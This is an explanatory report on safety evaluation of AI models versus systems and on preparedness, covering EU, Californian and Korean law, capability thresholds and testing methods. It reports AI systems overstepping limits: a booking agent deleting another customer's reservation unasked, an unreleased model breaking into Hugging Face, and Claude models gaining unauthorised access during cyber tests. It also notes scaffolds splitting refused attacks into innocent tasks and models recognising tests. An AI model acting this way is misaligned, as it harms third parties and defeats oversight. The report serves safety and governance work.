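# Safety Evaluation of AI Models, Safety Evaluation of AI Systems, and Safety Preparedness

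## How testing a model, testing a system and preparing for failure differ

AI safety evaluation means testing AI for the harm it might do. An organisation can test a trained model or the whole product built around it. Safety preparedness consists of the plans, controls, people and drills that let an organisation detect a failure, contain it, repair the damage and report it. Because all three practices are called "safety work" and one team may do them all, people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

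### The parts of a product

A shop's customer-service chatbot can illustrate the terms. When a customer types "Where is my parcel?", the chatbot looks up the order and answers.

The model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. It cannot open the shop's database by itself, so it relies on the scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold passes the customer's message and the earlier conversation to the model. When the model's output contains a request to look up an order, the scaffold runs the lookup and feeds the result back in. The shop adds written instructions, such as to discuss only orders and returns.

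A safeguard is any measure for preventing or limiting harm. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as a filter on incoming messages or a permission limit that lets the lookup tool return only the logged-in customer's orders. The system is all of this together, including the staff who take over when the chatbot gets stuck. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating systems as models situated in an application and models as components considered apart from any deployment.

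A configuration is one exact combination of model version, scaffold, instructions, tools and safeguards. If the shop moves to a newer model or gives the chatbot a tool for issuing refunds, it has a new configuration, and its old test results apply only to the previous one.

The company that trains the model and sells access to it is a provider, and the shop, which uses the chatbot in its own business, is a deployer. The distinctions between model and system and between provider and deployer also matter in law.

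### Three practices

Model evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do, which can differ. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing phishing email but decline nearly every request for one.

A model evaluation can include a scaffold, but testers use it to bring out the model's full ability, and it need not resemble any product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, testers use the best scaffolds available and a variant of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The field calls this elicitation. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique.

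System evaluation tests how a specific product behaves in a specific use. To test a shop's system, for example, the tester uses its exact configuration, logs in as one customer and tries to get another customer's address. The model's score on a phishing test has almost no bearing on whether that attempt succeeds.

Preparedness means planning for what happens if either answer proves wrong. If the chatbot does start giving out addresses, someone has to notice, so the shop needs to know in advance what signal would reveal the problem and how soon. Someone on the night shift also needs the authority and a button to turn off the lookup tool.

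| | Model evaluation | System evaluation | Safety preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | One version of the trained model, with whatever scaffold and settings bring out the most it can do | One exact configuration of the product, in its intended setting | The organisation: its monitoring, stop controls, staff and plans |
| Question answered | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | What does this product do in this use? | What happens when either answer proves wrong? |
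| Timing | During development, before release, and again for new versions | Before launch, and again after any significant change to the configuration | Plans and drills before launch, monitoring for as long as the system runs |
| Who can do it | The developer, and outside testers with enough access; a buyer can run simpler tests | Whoever assembled the product, together with the deployer, who knows the setting | Provider and deployer, each for the parts it can watch and switch off |
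| Result | Scores and judgements about abilities and tendencies | Failure rates and known weaknesses of that configuration | A response plan, people on call, stop controls that work, records of drills |
| In the chatbot's case | Can the model write a convincing phishing email? | Can one customer obtain another's address? | How soon would the shop notice a leak, and who could stop it? |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides the field a little differently. It contrasts "model safety evaluations", which examine only a model's outputs, with "contextual safety evaluations", which examine how access to a model changes what people manage to do. One example of a contextual evaluation is an uplift study, in which testers attempt a task with and without an AI model and researchers compare the results. Contextual evaluation overlaps with system evaluation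 but isn't the same, because an uplift study may not involve a finished product.

A study with human participants can reveal things that a test of a model's outputs cannot. CSET cites a 2024 study by the research institute RAND on planning biological attacks, in which participants' own expertise made more difference to their success than access to a language model did. Testing the model alone could not have shown this. The finding concerns the models of its time and should not reassure anyone about current ones. Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because people vary in skill and even in mood on the day.

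One small case from 2026 involves all three practices. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell an ABC News report about an Australian who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not check who was entitled to cancel a reservation, and it tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue. This moved the user up to third, but he had not told the agent to remove anyone. He immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation.

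Lu and Bengio classify the pursuit of a better place at someone else's expense as a model-level failure, and the missing ownership check as a system-level one. A model evaluation might have caught the tendency, and a system evaluation might have caught the missing check. Neither would have restored the other customer's place. That required an undo function or a staff member who could step in, which somebody had to arrange beforehand.

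### Where the distinction comes from

The separation of model from system predates modern AI and comes from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other machinery whose failures can kill people. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers in those fields use "safety" more narrowly than AI researchers do. They use it for the harm a system may do to its environment, as distinct from security, which concerns harm the environment may do to the system. On this definition the hazards all lie in the environment, so nobody can judge a mechanism safe without specifying where it will operate. This is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but not software on its own, which it considers only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

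*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software products that contain machine learning, takes the same view and also distinguishes safety from reliability. Reliability means that a component seldom fails, and safety means that the system does little harm when one does. In an example borrowed from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safer, even with thinner walls.

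Suppose the model behind a shop's chatbot fetches the wrong customer's order once in 10,000 conversations, and the shop handles 20,000 conversations a day. The chatbot would then leak about two orders a day. Training that makes the error ten times rarer would still leave a leak about every five days. A lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders prevents these leaks whatever the model's error rate, as long as the login is secure.

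The same reasoning applies to robustness, a property that researchers often measure in models. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* if every input *x′* within a small distance ε of *x* gives the same output:

d(*x*, *x′*) < ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

If the chatbot were robust, a typing error in the question would not change its answer. This is useful, but a robust model can still give the same wrong answer every time, so *Safety* classifies robustness under reliability.

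Bloomfield and Rushby lay out the traditional process in eight steps, and the steps explain who has to do what. Engineers

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system must achieve in it;
3. analyse the hazards;
4. write safety requirements;
5. check that those requirements deal with all the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it and verify that it meets the requirements;
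8. assemble the argument that all this is enough, known as a safety case or assurance case.

They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification at step 7. They trace the failures to step 5, often with roots in earlier steps. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. In AI, a great deal of effort goes into testing whether a model does what its developer specified, but the aircraft record suggests that a fatal mistake is more likely to be in the specification itself.

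AI makes both the early and late steps of the process harder. Nobody understands in detail how a learned model produces a particular output, which makes steps 6 and 7 hard for any system that contains one. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot describe the environment or list the hazards, because the model will go into thousands of products. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do steps 1 to 5. The developer of the chatbot's model does not know this shop's return policy, and the shop cannot look inside the model, so each lacks evidence that the other has.

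Model evaluation can reveal dangers that system evaluations miss. *Safety* states that a machine-learned model cannot be unsafe by itself, which is literally true, since a file of numbers on a disk hurts nobody. But a model that can find and exploit software flaws brings that ability to every product that uses it, including products whose builders never thought to test for it. Only the model's developer can discover this once, for everyone, before release.

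Preparedness has roots in the same tradition. Bloomfield and Rushby call for attention to recovery, both before and after a situation escalates, as well as to preventing the loss. The techniques that *Safety* lists for containing mistakes are also old. They include reversible actions and independent systems that detect errors and intervene.

### Reconciling the vocabularies

AI researchers concentrate on the model, software engineers on the quality of the whole system, and governance specialists on risks to people and society. The three groups use the same words for different things, and Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile their terminology in *Towards AI Safety*.

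The word "validation" can cause confusion because people use it differently. Machine-learning researchers use it to mean checking a model against held-back data during development. Xia and colleagues' harmonised vocabulary defines it as confirming that a model or system meets its users' intended uses and expectations, and defines verification as confirming that it meets its specified requirements. An engineer who reports that the chatbot "passed validation" may mean that it did well on the held-back data, but the shop's manager may think customers are getting the right answers.

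They also distinguish testing from evaluation. Testing means running the model or system on chosen cases and comparing the results with what should happen. Evaluation is broader and includes work that doesn't require running the model or system, such as reviewing a design or assessing risks.

They use parking to illustrate why evaluating the model is not enough. A car maker may find that its object recognition network performs excellently during parking, but the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Their definitions reflect this by including risk and impact assessment in system evaluation but not in model evaluation. They don't apply this distinction consistently, since their taxonomy lists risk among the things to evaluate in a model.

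Xia and colleagues also map evaluations to the stages of a system's life and to the organisations involved, adapting a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They distinguish six roles, which fit the chatbot as follows:

- The producer trains the model.
- The provider offers a product or service based on it, such as a ready-made chatbot.
- The partner supplies a related service, such as integration or auditing.
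- The deployer is the shop, which makes the chatbot available to its customers.
- The user is the customer typing the question.
- The affected entity is anyone the chatbot's behaviour touches, including a person whose address it gives away and who never used it.

The simpler division into provider and deployer treats the producer as part of the provider. The longer list makes it easier to see who is missing. Companies that produce models tend to leave the deployer out of their internal evaluations, according to Xia and colleagues, although the deployer knows most about the setting where the model is used.

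The paper is a short proposal that leaves the full framework to later work. It doesn't address how AI and non-AI components fit together, which is where the gym's booking software let the agent through. None of the terms it defines covers readiness for failure.

### What OpenAI means by "preparedness"

Readers will probably first see the word "preparedness" in the title of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where it has a different meaning from the one used here. OpenAI describes the framework as its approach to tracking and preparing for new AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Smaller harms, such as a chatbot leaking addresses, fall far below that threshold.

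The document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Most of it therefore concerns model evaluation and safeguards. Only a small part deals with preparing for failure, such as the monitoring of users and a promise to review safeguards that do not work as expected.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is preparedness in the ordinary sense. Staff assess a possible incident's severity, response teams contain it and look for the root cause, and the company determines whether it must report to the authorities. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most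 serious risks.

Less than three months later, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites the chief scientist's account that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

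OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers incident response and disclosure in a separate section from containing, testing and monitoring models. That section and the incident response plan are better starting points for judging how ready OpenAI is for a failure than the *Preparedness Framework*, which is useful mainly for its capability tests and safeguards.

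## Deciding what must be tested and who must test it

Before an organisation tests anything, it needs a list of the parts to test and who will test each one. Suppose the shop buys its chatbot ready-made from a software company, which built it on an AI laboratory's model. Three organisations now share the testing. The laboratory is the developer, the software company is the product builder, and the shop is the deployer.

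One way to make the list is to follow a customer's message through the product and write down everything it can reach. For the chatbot, that means the model, the instructions, the scaffold, the lookup tool, the order database, the login page and the staff who take over when the chatbot gets stuck. The three organisations should agree who can change each part, who has enough access to test it and who can switch it off. In the gym case, a list of "AI components" would have left out the gym's booking software, which lacked the ownership check and which the agent's user did not control.

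### Why the model needs its own tests

A company that builds a product on a model tests only that product, but the same model may be in thousands of others. Most of these companies also lack the means to test for the most dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers need biologists and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and often only the model's developer can provide both.

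Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can copy the model, train away its refusals and run it outside any product. The developer can't take the copies back, so it has to find out what the model can do before publishing the weights.

A model can also do harm before any product exists. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and still being tested. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, according to activeMind.legal's text of *Article 55*.

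### Why the product needs its own tests

The harm a model does depends on how it is used and who is affected. Suppose a model ranks text slightly lower when it contains a foreign-sounding name. This hardly matters in a film recommender, but in software that sorts job applications, it makes some people miss out on interviews. The model's developer can measure the tendency, but doesn't know which products will make it harmful or how many people each will affect.

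A product can also be safer than its model if it limits what the model can access, as the shop's restricted lookup tool does. Only a test of the product can confirm that the limit works.

Product tests are not enough. A builder tests the uses it has thought of, with its own safeguards in place, so these tests don't show what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy of the model.

### What scaffolds and tools add

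If training fixed what a model could do, the developer could test for dangerous abilities once and builders could rely on the result. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it does not. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that don't come from a better base model, and they describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each task while the model runs. One such technique brought a small model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
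- Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.
- Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

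The label is slightly imprecise, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A builder that fine-tunes a model creates a new version of it, and the developer's test results may no longer hold for that version.

These gains weaken the case for relying on the developer's tests. A developer may try ten scaffolds, and a customer may find a better one a month after release. Building a scaffold is much cheaper than training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can use it.

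They don't strengthen the case for testing only products, because attackers build products too and won't submit them for evaluation. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. Developers have to anticipate such attackers when testing the model.

Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations of these gains, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the model may still limit what a system can do. They argue that more people can now reach dangerous abilities, even if the maximum has not risen. That seems right, but their position paper has no new measurements. The Big Sleep example doesn't show how much the tools contributed, which would require testing the same model on the same code without them.

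A builder can compare how a model performs with a plain scaffold and inside the builder's own product. Suppose the model finds 5 of 40 planted software flaws with the plain scaffold and 18 of 40 inside the builder's security product. The model developer's result then understates what the product can do, so the builder has to test for misuse itself.

Goemans and colleagues would ask this only of some builders. Most products, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, do not significantly increase a model's most dangerous abilities. When a product does increase them a lot, they think its builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility, especially in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. This position benefits model developers, but Goemans and colleagues also want developers to keep testing with standard scaffolds and to tell builders the purpose and limits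 of those tests.

Developers should also state the resources they assumed. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking the most a model can do to asking what someone could get it to do with given resources and time. If a developer states that it assumed $10,000 of computation, a builder that plans to spend $100,000 on computation knows that the result doesn't cover its product.

### How EU law divides the duties

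The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, but it calls the company that supplies either one a "provider". The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause harm on a large scale. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and that the European Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

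The system rules apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans and assisting robotic surgery. Four articles matter most for testing and preparedness:

- Article 9 covers risk management throughout the system's life. In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. They must also test before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand.
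- Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17 covers quality management, which means written procedures for work such as testing and a clear division of responsibility among staff.
- Article 72 covers monitoring after the system goes on sale.

Article 55 is mostly about model evaluation, and Articles 9 and 15 are mostly about system evaluation. Articles 17 and 72 contain much of what an organisation needs for preparedness.

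None of the four articles applies to the shop's chatbot, because customer service isn't a high-risk use. If the model has systemic risk, its developer must test it for large-scale dangers, but a leaked address isn't one of those. Data protection law still applies to the leak, so the shop has good reason to test for it. If the shop used the same chatbot to screen job applicants, the chatbot would be a high-risk system.

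The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for AI systems but left the rules for AI models on the timetable in the original Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines on those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
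| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorters (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The delay means that for 16 months the Commission can fine the developer of the model inside a CV sorter, while the high-risk rules for the sorter itself don't yet apply. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A CV sorter launched in 2026 for private employers could therefore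 stay outside the rules for as long as its builder makes no significant design changes. Buyers should ask for test results whether or not the law requires the seller to comply.

### When one company makes both the model and the system

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities usually supervise systems. Under the Omnibus, however, the AI Office alone supervises the system if the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It can also demand information from the company. The AI Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

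National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of AI system even when one company made both the model and the system. These include systems related to regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

A laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model would therefore deal with the AI Office about both the model and the chatbot. In the shop's case, the laboratory and the software company are separate, so the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot. A national authority also supervises the shop, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider.

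A company with a single supervisor still has to meet the testing requirements in Article 55 for the model and, if the system is high-risk, those in Articles 9 and 15 for the system.

### Why the Code of Practice looks beyond the model

A developer can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it complies with Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the code that its safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. They still ask those providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the system that contains the model, the other software in it and the computation available when the model runs.

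Their reason is that these things change the model's effects and can defeat its safeguards. For example, a model may refuse to break into a network but carry out the steps when a scaffold presents them as separate, innocent-looking tasks. A developer that tested only the whole request would think the refusal training had worked.

The Code turns this into specific duties. Providers' tests must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the scaffolds and tools they expect customers to use. If providers sell products containing their own model, they must monitor it inside those products. They must also update their report to the AI Office if new tools, more computation or new kinds of product undermine their case that the risk is acceptable.

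Providers must take account of the products they have planned or considered, and of products that use similar models "if such integrations are known" to them. This wording is weak because a developer that never asks its customers what they are building has less to test. Samwald and colleagues call for cooperation with builders, but only in general terms.

The Code uses the word "model" to cover different versions of the same model, including versions with different tools or safeguards. A "model evaluation" under the Code may therefore test something close to a full configuration, but it won't test the shop's chatbot. The Code names four risks that every provider must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but a shop that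 wants to know whether its chatbot leaks addresses has to test for that with its builder.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Assigning a test to "the developer" still leaves open who at the developer does it. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, providers must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
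- Ownership belongs to executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from internal audit and, where appropriate, outsiders.

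A provider that follows this pattern, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. Small companies can use a lighter version. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities, the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

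A reviewer can check whether a company separates risk ownership from oversight by asking who owned the risk in the last release, who checked that person's work, and what happened when they disagreed. If the same person did both jobs, the company has not separated them, whatever its organisation chart shows. Product builders aren't subject to the Code, but they can ask the same questions. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date shouldn't be the only person who decides whether the product passed.

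### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates models. Goemans and colleagues count it among the laws that focus on how frontier developers build and release them. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a frontier safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, and report on the assessments when they release a new model. They largely choose which tests to run. SB 53 gives builders and deployers no testing duties, so a Californian shop would have to rely on its contract and on other laws.

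South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both levels. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria, and they must prepare to respond to safety incidents. Separately, companies need a risk management plan and human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and loan decisions. This two-level approach resembles the EU's, but enforcement is gentler for now because the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

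All three regimes use training compute to identify the most dangerous AI, but this measure misses gains made outside the model. A model just below the threshold stays below it even if someone adds a scaffold that makes the model far better at finding software flaws. An organisation deciding whether it needs demanding tests should therefore consider what its product can do as well as the legal threshold.

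### Dividing the work

If one company fills two of the roles below, it has to do the work in both columns.

| | Developer | Product builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must test | The model's dangerous abilities and tendencies, using strong scaffolds, with safeguards on and off | The exact product, including its tools and permissions, and any large gain in dangerous ability over the model alone | The product in its own setting, with its own data, accounts and staff |
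| Usually cannot test | Products it has never seen | The model without its safeguards | The inside of the model or the scaffold |
| Must be able to stop | Access to the model | The product, or any one tool in it | Its own use of the product, at any hour |
| Main EU duties | Article 53, and Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | Articles 9, 15, 17 and 72 if the system is high-risk | Following the instructions, human oversight and monitoring if the system is high-risk |

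The European Commission's text of *Article 53* already requires providers of general-purpose models to give builders enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. When the high-risk rules take effect, the builder of a high-risk system will also need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will provide.

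Another change in the Omnibus affects deployers. If the shop turns its chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The software company must then give the shop documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The shop should therefore read the terms before it changes how the chatbot is used.

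Whatever the law requires, each organisation should hand over what the next one can't find out for itself:

- **Developer to builder:** the exact model version, with notice before it changes; known limits and failures; the scaffold, tools, computing budget and safeguards used in each test; and the uses the developer advises against.
- **Builder to deployer:** the intended use; the configuration it tested and the failure rates it found; the settings the deployer must leave alone; how to stop the product; and whom to call.
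- **Deployer to builder:** the data and accounts it has connected; any new use it plans; and complaints, failures and near-misses. The builder passes on to the developer those that seem to come from the model.

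## Evaluating the trained model

The laboratory is the only one of the three organisations behind the shop's chatbot that can test the model on its own, with every safeguard off. It needs to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network (ability), and how often it does something harmful while working, such as deleting files nobody told it to delete (tendency).

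### Ability and tendency

To test what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, and they need to work as hard to elicit its abilities as a determined attacker would. If the ordinary version refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), testers can't tell whether it could have written one.

To test a model's tendencies, the tester needs the version that customers will get, since a model without its refusal training behaves differently. The tester should also pressure the model as little as possible. Someone who argues with a model for fifty messages until it misbehaves has learned that it can misbehave, but not how often it misbehaves for people who don't argue.

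| | Ability: can it? | Tendency: does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One without refusals | The one the developer will release |
| Elicitation | As much as a capable attacker could afford | Very little, in tasks like those of real users |
| Result | The best performance anyone achieved | How often the behaviour occurs |
| Typical error | A low score because the tester made a weak attempt | A clean record because the model recognised the test |

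Testers also try hard to provoke rare bad behaviour in models. This is a good way to find faults to fix, but the number of faults found isn't a failure rate, and a report should distinguish the two.

### Naming the harm and setting the threshold

An evaluation starts with a particular harm and the route to it. An unskilled criminal who wants to steal a small firm's customer records, for example, has to find a flaw in the firm's software, write an exploit, get into the network and copy the records without setting off an alarm. The laboratory should ask which of these steps stops such people today, because a model that helps with that step does the most damage. The laboratory might be able to measure such help with a simulated network that contains a hidden flaw, but not with a quiz on security terms.

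Next the laboratory sets a capability threshold. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two levels, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 concerns making known weapons and CB-2 concerns making novel ones.

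Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for argument, so the tester has to turn the threshold into scores before seeing any results. Afterwards, everyone who wants to release the model has a reason to decide that it did not reach the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, found this weakness in the biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

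Two cut-offs work better than one. For example, the laboratory might treat a model that solves fewer than 10 of 100 simulated break-ins as below the threshold and one that solves more than 40 as above it, and have experts examine anything in between. Low cut-offs cause false alarms and delay releases, but high ones leave no margin for the better techniques that someone will find after release. The laboratory also needs to link each test to the threshold it informs. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI groups its biology tests by whether they help assess the High or the Critical level.

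A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds, for novel weapons and for automating AI research, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anyone judging such a change should compare its date with the dates of the tests.

### Choosing the model version

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions that used the same underlying model with different safeguards. One benchmark in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) measures whether an agent can get dangerous sequences past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. SecureBio recorded how often each version refused.

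| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" | None | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | The model's own training | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | The model's own training | 100% |
| Three production versions | The model's own training and outside filters | 100% |

A tester with access only to the production versions would have seen them refuse every time. SecureBio found that with the filters off, the model itself hardly ever refused, although earlier pre-release models had always refused. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but its advice could still have worked for the dangerous one. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied the updated version on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. The repair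 to the model itself matters because attackers may trick the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

SecureBio also used the same benchmark to measure ability. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra scored without safeguards. So the model had nearly the same dangerous skill as its predecessor and, until the update, was far less likely to withhold it.

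Evaluators don't need to run every test on every version of a model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic also tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the safeguards it adds in production. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. An ability score for the underlying model therefore applies to both products, but a refusal rate measured on Fable doesn't apply to Mythos.

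Turning safeguards off makes a test more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Before starting, a tester should check that the test environment is sealed, not just tell the model that it is.

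The tester should also record the exact snapshot of the model. The research organisation METR observed Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the release, using a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early" (METR, 2026). If training continues after a test, somebody has to check whether the result still holds.

### Choosing the kind of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is inexpensive to run, so a developer can repeat it on every new version and compare the scores. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. Unlike a benchmark, they can follow up on a surprising answer, but they are expensive to hire and there are few of them. Human-uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are slow and their results are noisy.

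In a virology trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the system card. No participant produced a complete protocol. People using the newer model thus got closer to a working plan but still fell short, which a quiz score could not have shown.

Developers often use cheap tests first and move to expensive ones when the cheap ones are no longer conclusive. They have reached that point in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. A higher score would be little evidence of whether the model could help make a weapon. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mostly on red-teaming by people, and traced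 the newest automated CB-2 test to May 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks that autumn, which is very little time for repeated studies with human experts.

Benchmarks can become less informative in two ways. The first is saturation, when models score too high for the test to show which is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version of the test from June to August 2026. Readers who saw only the first score might overestimate the model's ability to exploit software flaws.

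The second is contamination, when test questions or answers get into the training data or onto web pages that the model can search. The model may then score well by remembering or looking up the answers. The ExploitBench gap could come from contamination or from harder tasks in the newer version. To tell these causes apart, a tester can run an older model that was trained before either version appeared. If it does about equally well on both, the newer tasks are probably no harder. The tester can also reword the questions, since a score raised by contamination tends to fall when the wording changes.

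Unpublished questions are the best protection. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Stephen Turner (2026), who writes about computational biology, describes one such test, Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. The drawback is that with only 21 items, a single item moves the average by almost five percentage points.

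### Eliciting the model's full ability

To elicit a model's ability, the tester improves the instructions, adds tools, allows more computation and attempts, and may train the model on similar tasks. Spending more on this than the attacker in the threat model could afford leaves a margin for techniques that people discover later.

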